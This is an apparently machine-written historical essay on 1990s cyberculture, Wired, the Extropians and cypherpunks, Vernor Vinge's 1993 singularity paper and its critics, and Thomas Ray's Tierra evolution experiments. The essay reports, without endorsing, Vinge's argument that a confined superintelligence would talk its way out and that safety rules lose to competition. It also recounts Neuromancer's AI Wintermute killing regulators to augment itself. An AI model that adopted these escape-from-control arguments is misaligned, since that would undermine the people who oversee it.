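# 1990s Cyberculture, Techno-Libertarian Optimism and Early Thought About the Singularity

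## What 1990s cyberculture was and who belonged to it

Cyberculture was a loose movement of writers, programmers, artists and entrepreneurs who, in the late 1980s and the 1990s, treated computer networks as the start of a new society. Its centre was the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members met on electronic discussion boards and mailing lists, at conferences and parties, and in the pages of a few magazines, the best known of which became Wired. Most of them talked about the internet, virtual reality and the future of business. A smaller number also had early, serious discussions about machines that would surpass human intelligence, and the two conversations shared readers, vocabulary and many political views. Stevenson (2013), in *The web as exception*, counted 51 Wired articles in 1994 that used the movement's favourite word, cyberspace, and only four in 2001.

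### From the Whole Earth Catalog to Wired

Few young radicals of the 1960s thought computers were liberating. In 1964, student protesters at Berkeley hung punch cards round their necks, with holes spelling "STRIKE", because the computer stood for the bureaucracy they were fighting. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner (2006) asks how computers came to represent a digital utopia modelled on hippie communes, and finds much of the answer in Stewart Brand's career.

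In 1968 Brand began publishing the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to tools for the tens of thousands of young Americans who were then setting up communes. According to Turner, it included fringed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes, but also Hewlett-Packard calculators and the writings of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things steer themselves by feedback. That December Brand worked a video camera for the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer with a mouse, keyboard and screen. Most of the communes failed. In 1985 Brand helped start the WELL (the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), a dial-up discussion system where old hippies, hackers, journalists and futurists argued by text. In 1995 he told readers of Time that the computer revolution was the real legacy of the sixties.

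Mondo 2000, which ran from 1989 to 1998, was the wilder descendant. Ken Goffman and Allison Kennedy edited it from Berkeley under the names R.U. Sirius and Queen Mu, and Stevenson puts its peak circulation at 100,000, in 1993. In their first editorial they promised "radical assaults on the limits of biology, gravity and time". Their 1992 anthology was arranged alphabetically, from aphrodisiacs to zines, and covered artificial life, brain implants, longevity, nanotechnology and smart drugs. It is hard to say how much of this they meant. One cover carried the slogan "Guaranteed Read Proof!", which the editors had taken from a hostile review. Still, readers who bought Mondo for the house music could also come across the idea of self-copying molecular machines.

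Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, a couple who had run a small computer magazine in Amsterdam, launched Wired in San Francisco in January 1993. Rossetto was editor and publisher, and Metcalfe was president. They hired Kevin Kelly as executive editor. Kelly had edited the Whole Earth Review, the quarterly that grew out of Brand's catalogue. According to David Karpf, a media scholar who read all the magazine's back issues, Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab invested $75,000 in Wired in exchange for a tenth of the business and a back-page column.

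Rossetto stated *Wired*'s mission in its first issue, which did not mention the internet. In a letter that the Grolier Club's *Wired* entry reproduces, he wrote that the magazine was about "the most powerful people on the planet today: the Digital Generation," not about technology. In another passage, which Elon University keeps in a database of early internet predictions, he complained that the computer press ignored "social changes so profound their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire".

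Wired sold well anyway. Its circulation was about 100,000 by the end of 1993, level with Mondo's best year, and 300,000 by 1996. An announcement about the magazine's sale, which David Bennahum (1998) forwarded to a mailing list in May 1998, gave a figure of 400,000. Rossetto had spent the magazine's revenue on web ventures and had tried and failed twice in 1996 to take the company public. In 1998 he and Metcalfe lost control of the company to investors, who sold the magazine to Condé Nast. By Karpf's count, about 90 per cent of the editorial staff stayed.

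### What cyberpunk fiction supplied

Members of 1990s cyberculture took much of their imagery from cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction that set high technology among criminals, drifters and giant corporations. Its central book is William Gibson's novel Neuromancer (1984). Gibson had coined "cyberspace" two years earlier, and in the novel it is a bright landscape of data that a hacker enters by plugging in his nervous system. The hero, Case, is a burnt-out hacker for hire. Corporations and rich families hold most of the power in his world, and national governments have little.

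Gibson's novel does not recommend the future it describes, which is violent and squalid. Streeter (2005) argues in *The Moment of Wired* that the book appealed to office workers as romance because it turned typing at a keyboard into exploration. John Perry Barlow did the most to bring the word "cyberspace" into ordinary speech. He was a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In December 1992 he told a conference of American intelligence officers that linked computers had created a place, that he and his co-founder had named it after Gibson's, and that those who understood this were "natives of the future", while everyone else might always be an immigrant. The text of the talk was circulating on mailing lists by February 1993.

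Neuromancer, the milieu's most famous novel, also contains a regulator of artificial intelligence. In Gibson's world AIs are legal, and one even has limited citizenship, but an international agency called the Turing Registry limits how intelligent they can become. An AI that starts to make itself smarter can expect the Turing police to destroy it. Wintermute, one of these AIs, hires the hero, Case, through intermediaries to break the restraints that keep it from merging with a second AI. Three Turing agents arrest Case for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence, but Wintermute kills them and the merger goes ahead. The novel's readers in the milieu therefore encountered the idea of an agency with treaty powers over machine intelligence, but as an obstacle that fails to stop the hero.

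### How a counterculture came to favour markets

By the mid-1990s Wired's editors were publishing veterans of the WELL beside George Gilder, a conservative writer on technology, and had put Newt Gingrich, the Republican congressman, on a cover. Turner explains this by a split within the 1960s counterculture. The New Left marched and organised to win political power, while the people he calls the New Communalists thought politics was bankrupt and expected change to come from small-scale technology and altered consciousness. Cybernetics suited the New Communalists because it let them picture society as a web of information that could keep itself in balance without anyone in command.

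The same distaste for politics helped to end the communes, because most of them could not settle everyday questions of how to govern themselves. Turner shows that in the early 1980s Brand came to see computer engineers as the true heirs of the project. Brand then went into corporate consulting and in 1987 co-founded the Global Business Network, which ran planning workshops for large firms. Gingrich's Republicans despised the hedonism of the sixties, but they too admired entrepreneurs and technical elites and wanted less government. Brand's wing of the counterculture had embraced technology and enterprise almost from the start, so Turner rejects the familiar story that business captured an innocent movement.

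That history covers a well-connected few and doesn't explain why so many other people wanted to read them. Streeter looks at the readers. The first office workers online were the graduate students, engineers, middle managers and reporters who typed their own documents, and their bosses came later. The federal government had a plan for computer networks, which its supporters called the information superhighway. A bill from Senator Al Gore, which President George H. W. Bush signed in 1991, provided $2.9 billion over five years for a national research network. This followed the post-war American pattern in which public money pays for the risky early work and companies then commercialise it.

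Streeter argues that the superhighway was a sensible, dull idea, and that cyberspace was neither sensible nor dull. Office workers in cubicles had seen the internet coming when executives and officials had not, so it was natural to wonder what else the authorities had missed. Rossetto habitually said of such people that "they just don't get it", a phrase that flattered those who did and made doubt embarrassing. Then in 1995 Netscape, a young web browser company with almost no revenue, went public with enormous success, and it began to look possible to overthrow the hierarchy and get rich at the same time.

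How far Rossetto personally set the political tone is uncertain. He had been a libertarian activist as a student, and Karpf describes an earlier cyberculture that mixed communal and libertarian, hippie and corporate ideas until Wired made the libertarian ones dominant. But Karpf also allows that, so soon after the Cold War, perhaps only a magazine with those politics could have grown so large. In a comment on Karpf's essay, a former Wired editor objected that the staff had heralded a huge change without being optimistic as such. That is hard to reconcile with what Metcalfe said in a 1994 interview that Elon University records: "We're profoundly optimistic about how we can use technology to change things."

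### Libertarianism and spontaneous order

Libertarians hold that people should be free to do as they choose with their own bodies and property as long as they do not use force or fraud against others. Most would keep a small state to run courts, police and defence, but the most radical would leave even those to private firms. Cyberlibertarians added that computer networks make individuals freer, and that governments should not and cannot control the networks. Two British critics, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, disparagingly called this mix of hippie style and faith in markets the Californian Ideology.

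Many of these people based their politics on a theory from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. He used the term "spontaneous order" for order that arises from many separate decisions without a central plan, as in languages and markets. His best-known illustration, from a 1945 essay, concerns tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers begin to use less tin, although hardly any of them know what happened. No planner could collect all the local facts in time to give the same instructions. Hayek concluded that central planners fail because they lack knowledge, however clever or well-meaning they are. His readers in California did not always mention that he accepted a legal framework and a minimum income for the destitute.

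Programmers had their own reasons to find this persuasive. They knew from work that a large system soon outgrows any one person's understanding, and that small parts following simple rules can produce behaviour nobody designed. The internet seemed to be a working example, since it passes messages from machine to machine with no central exchange. In 1988 the programmer Mark S. Miller and the engineer K. Eric Drexler went further, proposing, partly on the basis of Hayek's argument, that pieces of software should buy memory and processor time from one another at market prices. Awkwardly for this view, the Defense Department had funded much of Engelbart's laboratory from 1963 and had built the network that grew into the internet.

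### Extropians and cypherpunks

The Extropians combined these politics with a wish to transcend the human condition. They were transhumanists, who believed that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Max More, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, in 50 copies. A mailing list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. For several years, More's statement of the group's principles included spontaneous order. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew some of the members, reports in his critical essay *The Extropian Creed* that the magazine reached several thousand subscribers and that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He connects the movement with Drexler, Kelly, the AI pioneer Marvin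 Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, though some of them were probably heroes to the group more than members of it. More and Moravec disagreed about what superhuman machines would mean for everyone else. More wrote of superior beings who would "exude benevolence", whereas Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that humans would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and seemed untroubled by this.

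The cypherpunks wanted to use mathematics to protect people from the state. Eric Hughes, Timothy May and John Gilmore, all programmers or engineers, began holding meetings in the Bay Area in 1992 and soon had a busy mailing list. Jude Milhon, an editor at Mondo 2000, coined the name. Their main tool was public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can unlock it. American export law then treated strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government with spare keys. The cypherpunks responded by writing encryption software and giving it away, reasoning that no official could recall a program once it had spread. May expected this to lead to "crypto anarchy", in which people would trade and talk out of any government's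 sight.

The two mailing lists had many readers in common, who read about both the case against regulating encryption and the hope of superhuman intelligence. May posted to both lists, as did Hal Finney, who helped write the encryption program PGP and explained electronic cash to the readers of Extropy. Nick Szabo, who developed the idea of contracts that software enforces, and Wei Dai, a younger cryptographer who designed an early scheme for digital money, also posted to both.

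### Nanotechnology, superintelligence and the singularity

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of products atom by atom with molecular machines, some of which might copy themselves. If they worked, these machines could make almost anything cheaply and perhaps repair living cells. Drexler set out the idea in a scientific paper in 1981 and then for the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The historian W. Patrick McCray shows in *California Dreamin'* that the idea was closely tied to the circles described above. Brand joined the board of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in Palo Alto to promote nanotechnology, and programmers who had made money in Silicon Valley sent donations. Peterson thought they gave because they loved the notion that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits." Many academic scientists were scornful,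 partly because Drexler did no laboratory work. Drexler called his work exploratory engineering, meaning the design of things that nobody yet has the tools to build.

A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including science, strategy, persuasion and calculation. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence could be a computer, an enhanced human or some combination.

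The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" in 1993 to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human forecasts stop working. Others used it more loosely. Goertzel defines it as the moment when artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence, and he describes a young Extropian, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had built a programme around it. Yudkowsky wanted to write a modest AI that could modify its own code and so make itself smarter and smarter. Max More and his friends were working on longer lives and Eric Drexler on molecular machines, but Yudkowsky thought it best to build something smarter than any of them and let it solve those problems too.

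## Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper on the singularity and its first readers

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his web page, he dates his first use of the singularity in print to a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine Omni. He made the full argument at the end of March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the paper he presented there, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

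### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes made Vinge more confident that it would happen, since only one of them has to work.

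All but the biological route depend on computer hardware, which had improved very steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In December 2026, with four years of that window left, AI is ahead of skilled people in some fields, though not in almost every field. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks.

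Vinge was less sure about the hardware than his narrow range of dates suggests. At an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines on how to build a machine that thinks, a minority believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, so computers might be ten billion times too weak. If that was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and no machine would ever wake up.

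Vinge's argument for a runaway in machine intelligence starts from evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection does, because the trials have to take place in the world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. A machine that ran them much faster again would create a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. It could also design a more intelligent successor in less time than its own design had taken, and the successor could do the same. The British statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Good expected the first such machine to be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

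Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. No one would expect a sped-up dog's mind to produce a human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of thought. The distinction creates a problem for his argument, because his comparison with evolution is about speed and so supports the weak kind, but his claim that human forecasts stop working depends on the strong kind. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what happens after the first superhuman machine.

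### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge dealt with prevention in one paragraph. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue. The reasoning can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superhuman intelligence is possible, and a series of advances in automation leads to it.
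2. Every one of these advances brings an economic, military or artistic advantage.
3. The advantage is so compelling that if some people obey a ban, somebody else will go ahead.
4. A ban therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first": it changes who makes the advance, and nothing else that matters.
5. So if the singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge made his conclusion conditional on the first premise, that superhuman machines are possible. He mentioned the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against machine minds. The condition is reasonable, because a ban would be unnecessary if superhuman machines were impossible.

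The second premise is plausible for the early steps, since a firm with better software beats its rivals and an army with better guidance systems wins battles. But it looks wrong for the last step, because Vinge himself says the finished machine will not serve anybody. A government that understood this would have no reason to want the machine. Vinge, however, expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only "tweaking some parameters". If nobody can tell which step is the last, each step will still look profitable. The premise then survives, but only because of ignorance that testing and research might reduce.

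The third premise needs only one defector, which makes it a strong argument against a ban in a single country. Treaties have failed in this way. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them. But the defector has to be capable of finishing the work. If every government is in deadly fear, as Vinge supposes, that leaves a government that cheats, or a company or private group that hides from all of them. Whether such a group could succeed depends on how much money, equipment and talent the work takes. Vinge does not discuss this, though with computers getting cheaper every year he had some reason to expect the number of capable groups to grow. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who commented on the essay in 1998, brought up nuclear weapons. He wrote that the United States could not stop other countries from getting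 them, but that the nuclear powers eventually managed to discourage their spread.

I find the fourth premise the weakest.

A ban that fails to prevent the singularity may still delay it, and Vinge wrote that he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand years away rather than twenty. It may also matter a good deal who reaches it first and how careful they are. The only government measure he considers is an outright ban, not licences, inspections or limits on the size of experiments. His argument works well against a ban on AI by one country alone, but it does not show that governments can do nothing useful.

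Vinge's argument follows the logic of an arms race and does not depend on liking markets or disliking the state. He also used it against Eric Drexler, who had proposed to confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The captives would have more than eleven days of thought for every second of their masters' time, and would surely talk their way out. He argued that building in rules would not work either, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

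The only ban Vinge mentions comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where the law forbids "a machine in the form of the mind of man". He cut even this from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version of the essay for a wider public, and shortened the NASA text's phrase about "passing laws, or having customs" to "forbidding".

Twelve years later, Vinge still thought that banning research was futile, but he had become more interested in the speed of the change. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) contrasted a "soft takeoff", which takes years, with a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. One of his examples was the climax of a military arms race, so he now saw danger in the same competition that he had cited in 1993 to dismiss bans. He proposed encouraging public research on improving human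 intelligence, so that many thoughtful people could keep up with events.

### The Internet as a superhuman being

Much of the 1993 paper is about what Vinge called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable. He thought this would be easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better software for group work, and experiments in connecting computers to the brain.

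Vinge sounds most like the readers of Wired when he discusses the Internet, the last of his projects for computer science departments. He told the NASA audience that it was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might bring on the singularity first. He described Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups where administrators solved one another's problems, as a "group mind", and thought that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without it. He took the "very anarchy" of the Internet's growth as evidence of its potential.

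That last inference came easily to people who believed in spontaneous order and already saw the Internet as an example of it. But a system's unplanned growth does not show that it will think, or that its thoughts will be kind. Vinge himself warned in the NASA text that even an Internet that woke up along with all mankind could look like a nightmare. He had hoped to find intelligence amplification clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers feared that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a machine built from nothing might be gentler than a creature descended from predators.

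A slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, which kept the anarchy and the sinister elite but dropped the warning about the waking Internet. Stewart Brand wrote in an introductory note that people often mentioned Vinge's story "True Names" (1981) alongside Neuromancer as an inspiration to the pioneers of online life. Readers therefore met the argument as the work of a novelist they already admired. In January 1995, Wired published an article, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, that quoted Vinge on the end of the human era. He told the magazine that things beyond that point were "completely unknowable".

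### The Extropians in the press

Vinge's idea took hold among the Extropians. Moravec gave the keynote at their first conference, in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, and the published proceedings include his paper *The Age of Robots* (1994). The journalist Ed Regis also attended, and Wired published his article "Meet the Extropians" that October. James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist who is critical of the Extropians' politics, writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that the article greatly increased the group's visibility.

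In March 1995 the London newspaper The Observer put the Extropians on the cover of its magazine. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) described a Sunday in a Los Angeles apartment with a young man called Jay Prime Positive, who wanted several bodies once he had copied his mind into a computer. Members greeted each other by linking hands and reaching upwards. Jay's version ended with a leap towards the stars, but the ceiling was too low for it. Max More argued that people pollute the air and the oceans because nobody owns them, and that both should become private property. He wanted an economic system "without people in the middle" setting prices or drawing up a national medical plan.

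McClellan counted only about 360 paid-up members of the Extropian movement and another 500 people who followed the mailing list, and the Extropy Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. Yet he did not think the Extropians were simply cranks, because he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discussing the same ideas. His article covers frozen brains, mind copying and floating free states but never mentions the singularity, which an outsider in 1995 did not yet see as central to the movement.

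Moravec held the harshest view of what superhuman machines would mean for people. He made his 1993 remark about the second stage of a rocket when the critic Mark Dery asked him about the social and economic consequences of intelligent robots. Moravec called these consequences "largely irrelevant" and asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct. By Goertzel's account, Dery replied that he would not compare failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec said, "But I would." Goertzel thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Still, the exchange shows where a belief in inevitability can lead. Vinge thought people could not stop the singularity but could influence how it began, as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. Moravec's view left nothing worth influencing, and so no reason to have a policy.

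### What the surveys found

The best figures on the Extropians' politics come from a poll of their mailing list in February and March 2002. Hughes reports that 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, 18 per cent liberals or left-wing, 5 per cent conservatives or moderates and 7 per cent apolitical, while 15 per cent chose "other". More than 80 per cent were male. On average they expected the next great upheaval in human affairs in 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event. Hughes does not say how many people answered, and the respondents chose themselves, so the poll is a rough guide to the most active members nine years after Vinge's paper.

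Surveys of other transhumanists produced different results. The World Transhumanist Association, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to found in the late 1990s as a broader alternative to the Extropians, surveyed its members a few years later. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a hostile note that omits the sample size, reports that 90 per cent of the respondents were male and that almost a third expected new technology to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2040. In 2013 Hughes's own organisation, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), received more than 400 replies to a survey of its readers, and 48 per cent of them chose the label "technoprogressive", which usually went with left-wing views. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half supported both transhumanism and the belief in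 a coming singularity. The survey shows that people can expect a singularity without being libertarians, but it does not prove that transhumanists had changed their minds since 2002, because a left-leaning institute attracts left-leaning readers.

*Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanist political thought since the First World War, finds plans that range from a Marxist world state to a world run entirely by markets. The technology therefore did not require the Extropians' politics, which came from their time and place. Hughes suggests that libertarianism and the idea of the singularity went together so well in the 1990s because a singularity that arrives by itself requires no collective action, which suited people who already distrusted it. But even the less libertarian transhumanists were wary of bans. In their declaration of 1998, Bostrom and his colleagues acknowledged that advanced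 technology could end intelligent life, and they wanted a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. They also wrote that openness to new technology offered better prospects than trying to prohibit it.

### The replies of 1998

In September 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, organised a debate about Vinge's idea on the Extropians' mailing list and collected comments from about a dozen people. Most argued about how fast the change would be and whether anyone could foresee its results, and they hardly discussed what a government might do.

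The novelist David Brin believed that a singularity was likely, mainly because the alternative was too awful. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and people needed to become wiser quickly. But he also thought that Western suspicion of authority, which he valued, could go too far. If people stopped trusting even their best institutions, their civilisation might collapse before it reached a singularity. Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all work because people can hold one another to account, which requires open flows of information. He mocked the hope that encryption and anonymity would set everyone free, a direct challenge to the cypherpunks among his readers. However, he did not say who should hold the builders of a superhuman machine to account.

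Bostrom objected to the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. If that were true, he argued, there would be no reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager, declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that any attempt to delay it would only make extinction more likely. He later abandoned this view.

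More himself was a sceptic who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was confident that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would quickly follow. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not made anyone dramatically smarter. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

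Hanson disputed the idea that self-improvement would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Suppose an engineer can make itself 1 per cent smarter, that this makes it work 1 per cent faster, and that each improvement is no harder than the last. If the first step takes a year, the second takes a year divided by 1.01, the third a year divided by 1.01 squared, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 101 years, by which time intelligence has become infinite. But if each step is 2 per cent harder than the one before, each takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Hanson thought that the steps do get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Teachers begin with the most valuable concepts, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up progress in chips, because the chips had become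 harder to design. He argued that a faster mind would raise output once but need not raise the rate of growth after that.

These are good objections to an explosion within days or weeks. They do not rule out a fast one, because Hanson's examples are all of humans, who cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own brains. Neither More nor Hanson applied the objections to Vinge's argument about prevention, but if superhuman intelligence would take years or decades to change the world, legislatures would have time to notice it and respond.

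Vinge answered on 16 September. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past progress. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff growing out of large numbers of small connected devices. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software, though he called it foolish to bet on any of these outcomes. Hanson, who had wanted a precise theory to test, gave up the same day. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. As far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

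## Artificial life: the Tierra program and the idea that intelligence would be grown

Vinge used evolution only as a comparison. Around 1990 other researchers were running it on computers, in a field called artificial life, which builds software or machines that reproduce, vary and evolve. Its best-known program is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware first ran in January 1990. The Fall 1992 issue of the Whole Earth Review featured Steven Levy's book on artificial life, according to the historian Thomas Moynihan's *The Code is Alive*. Kevin Kelly, soon to be executive editor of Wired, interviewed Ray at length. Kelly came to believe that nobody would ever design a mind, and that people would have to grow one.

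### How Tierra worked

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counted a system as living if it copies itself and can evolve in an open-ended way. Most earlier simulations failed this test because the programmer wrote a rule that scored candidates and chose which to copy. Ray thought such artificial selection could "never be as creative as natural selection". Tierra has no score, and a program succeeds only by leaving copies of itself.

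Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions, and its inhabitants are short programs, which he called creatures. Each creature has its own simulated processor and block of memory. Other creatures can't write to that block, but they can read and run the code in it.

A routine called the slicer gives each creature in turn a little processor time. Ray could set it to favour small programs, large ones or neither. Since every copy takes up memory, the soup soon fills. When it is about 80 per cent full, a second routine, the reaper, begins to remove creatures from the top of a queue. Newborn creatures join at the bottom and move up as others die, and a creature whose instructions cause errors moves up faster.

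Tierra creates variation by deliberately introducing errors. It flips one bit (a 0 to a 1, or the reverse) somewhere in the soup for roughly every 10,000 instructions it runs, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that creatures copy. Occasionally an instruction also runs slightly wrong, for instance adding two to a number instead of one.

Almost any random change to a normal program breaks it, so Ray invented a language that tolerated such changes better and had only 32 instructions. In most machine languages, a command to jump to another part of the program gives an exact address. In Tierra it gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the processor searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped. Ray took the idea from biology, where two molecules interact because their surfaces fit together.

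Ray wrote the first creature, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which only form the patterns that mark places in the code. The ancestor finds the marks at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a block of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. Then it divides, and the copy receives its own processor. A single ancestor filled the soup with about 375 creatures in some 400,000 instructions, which took about two minutes on his Toshiba laptop.

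### Parasites and their hosts

Ray had not designed any parasites, but they typically appeared within the first few million instructions. The first kind had 45 instructions and came from one flipped bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the creature. A change to the last bit of instruction 42 turns the first pattern into the second. A creature born with this mutation finds the false end mark when it measures itself, calculates its length as 45, and copies only that much. Its offspring lacks the copying routine, which was in the part left out.

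The offspring can still reproduce if it has a suitable neighbour:

1. The parasite measures itself, stores its own address and length in its processor, and reserves a block of 45 instructions.
2. It calls the copying routine, so its processor searches for the pattern 1100.
3. The parasite's own code does not contain the pattern. The search continues outwards and finds it in a host, provided one lies within about 200 to 400 instructions.
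4. The parasite's processor now runs the host's copying routine. That routine copies whatever the stored numbers point to, and since they point to the parasite, it makes another parasite.
5. When the routine ends, the processor returns to the parasite's own code, which completes the division.

The host's own processor carries on as before, so the host suffers no direct harm, but it has to compete with more and more parasites. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach. Their failed calls count as errors and move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

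Hosts with 79 instructions then evolved, and at least some of them resisted the parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced for a while and then died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions "of unknown origin" in place of one.

Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites. When a parasite's processor entered a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite replaced the stored address and length with its own. The processor never returned to the parasite's code and from then on made hyper-parasites. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Some later creatures had only 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions evolved to exploit them.

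The parasites also preserved variety. Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated the experiment with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Evolution also improved on Ray's programming. He told Kelly in *Out of Control* (1994) that he had expected it to shorten his 80-instruction ancestor to about 75. After running the program overnight, he found a creature of 22 instructions that copied itself without using another creature's code. An MIT student who tried to write such a program by hand could not get below 31. This is good evidence that blind variation and selection can beat a competent programmer at a small, well-defined task, but much weaker evidence for Ray's remark that it seems "rather easy to create life", since he had written the first self-copying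 program and its world himself.

### The plan to put Tierra on the Internet

Ray began this work when the press was full of alarm about computer viruses. In *Artificial Life*, Levy (1992) describes the worry that evolving programs might escape onto networks, and recounts how Christopher Langton, who had named the field, and the physicist Doyne Farmer told Ray to confine his creatures. Ray wrote that viruses which kept changing their code could be hard to eradicate. His simulated computer dealt with the danger, because a real computer treats everything inside the simulation as data and cannot run a Tierran creature as a program. Scientists suggested these precautions to one another, and no official was involved.

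Ray next wanted to run Tierra on a far larger scale. According to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, he presented two plans at the Fourth Conference on Artificial Life in the summer of 1994, one to protect rainforest in Costa Rica and the other to release Tierra on the Internet. He estimated that a single computer big enough for the experiment would cost $300 million, the California Academy of Sciences reported that year, so he set out to use spare processing time on thousands of ordinary computers. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago that produced most of the main groups of animals. People would then harvest any useful creatures and turn them into software.

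Ray's *Network Tierra FAQ* compared the reserve to the World Wide Web, which also runs on programs that volunteers host on their own machines. Creatures would travel between the simulated computers but would be unable to reach the rest of anyone's disk. Ray admitted that support would depend at first on "the level of faith that people put in the evolutionary process".

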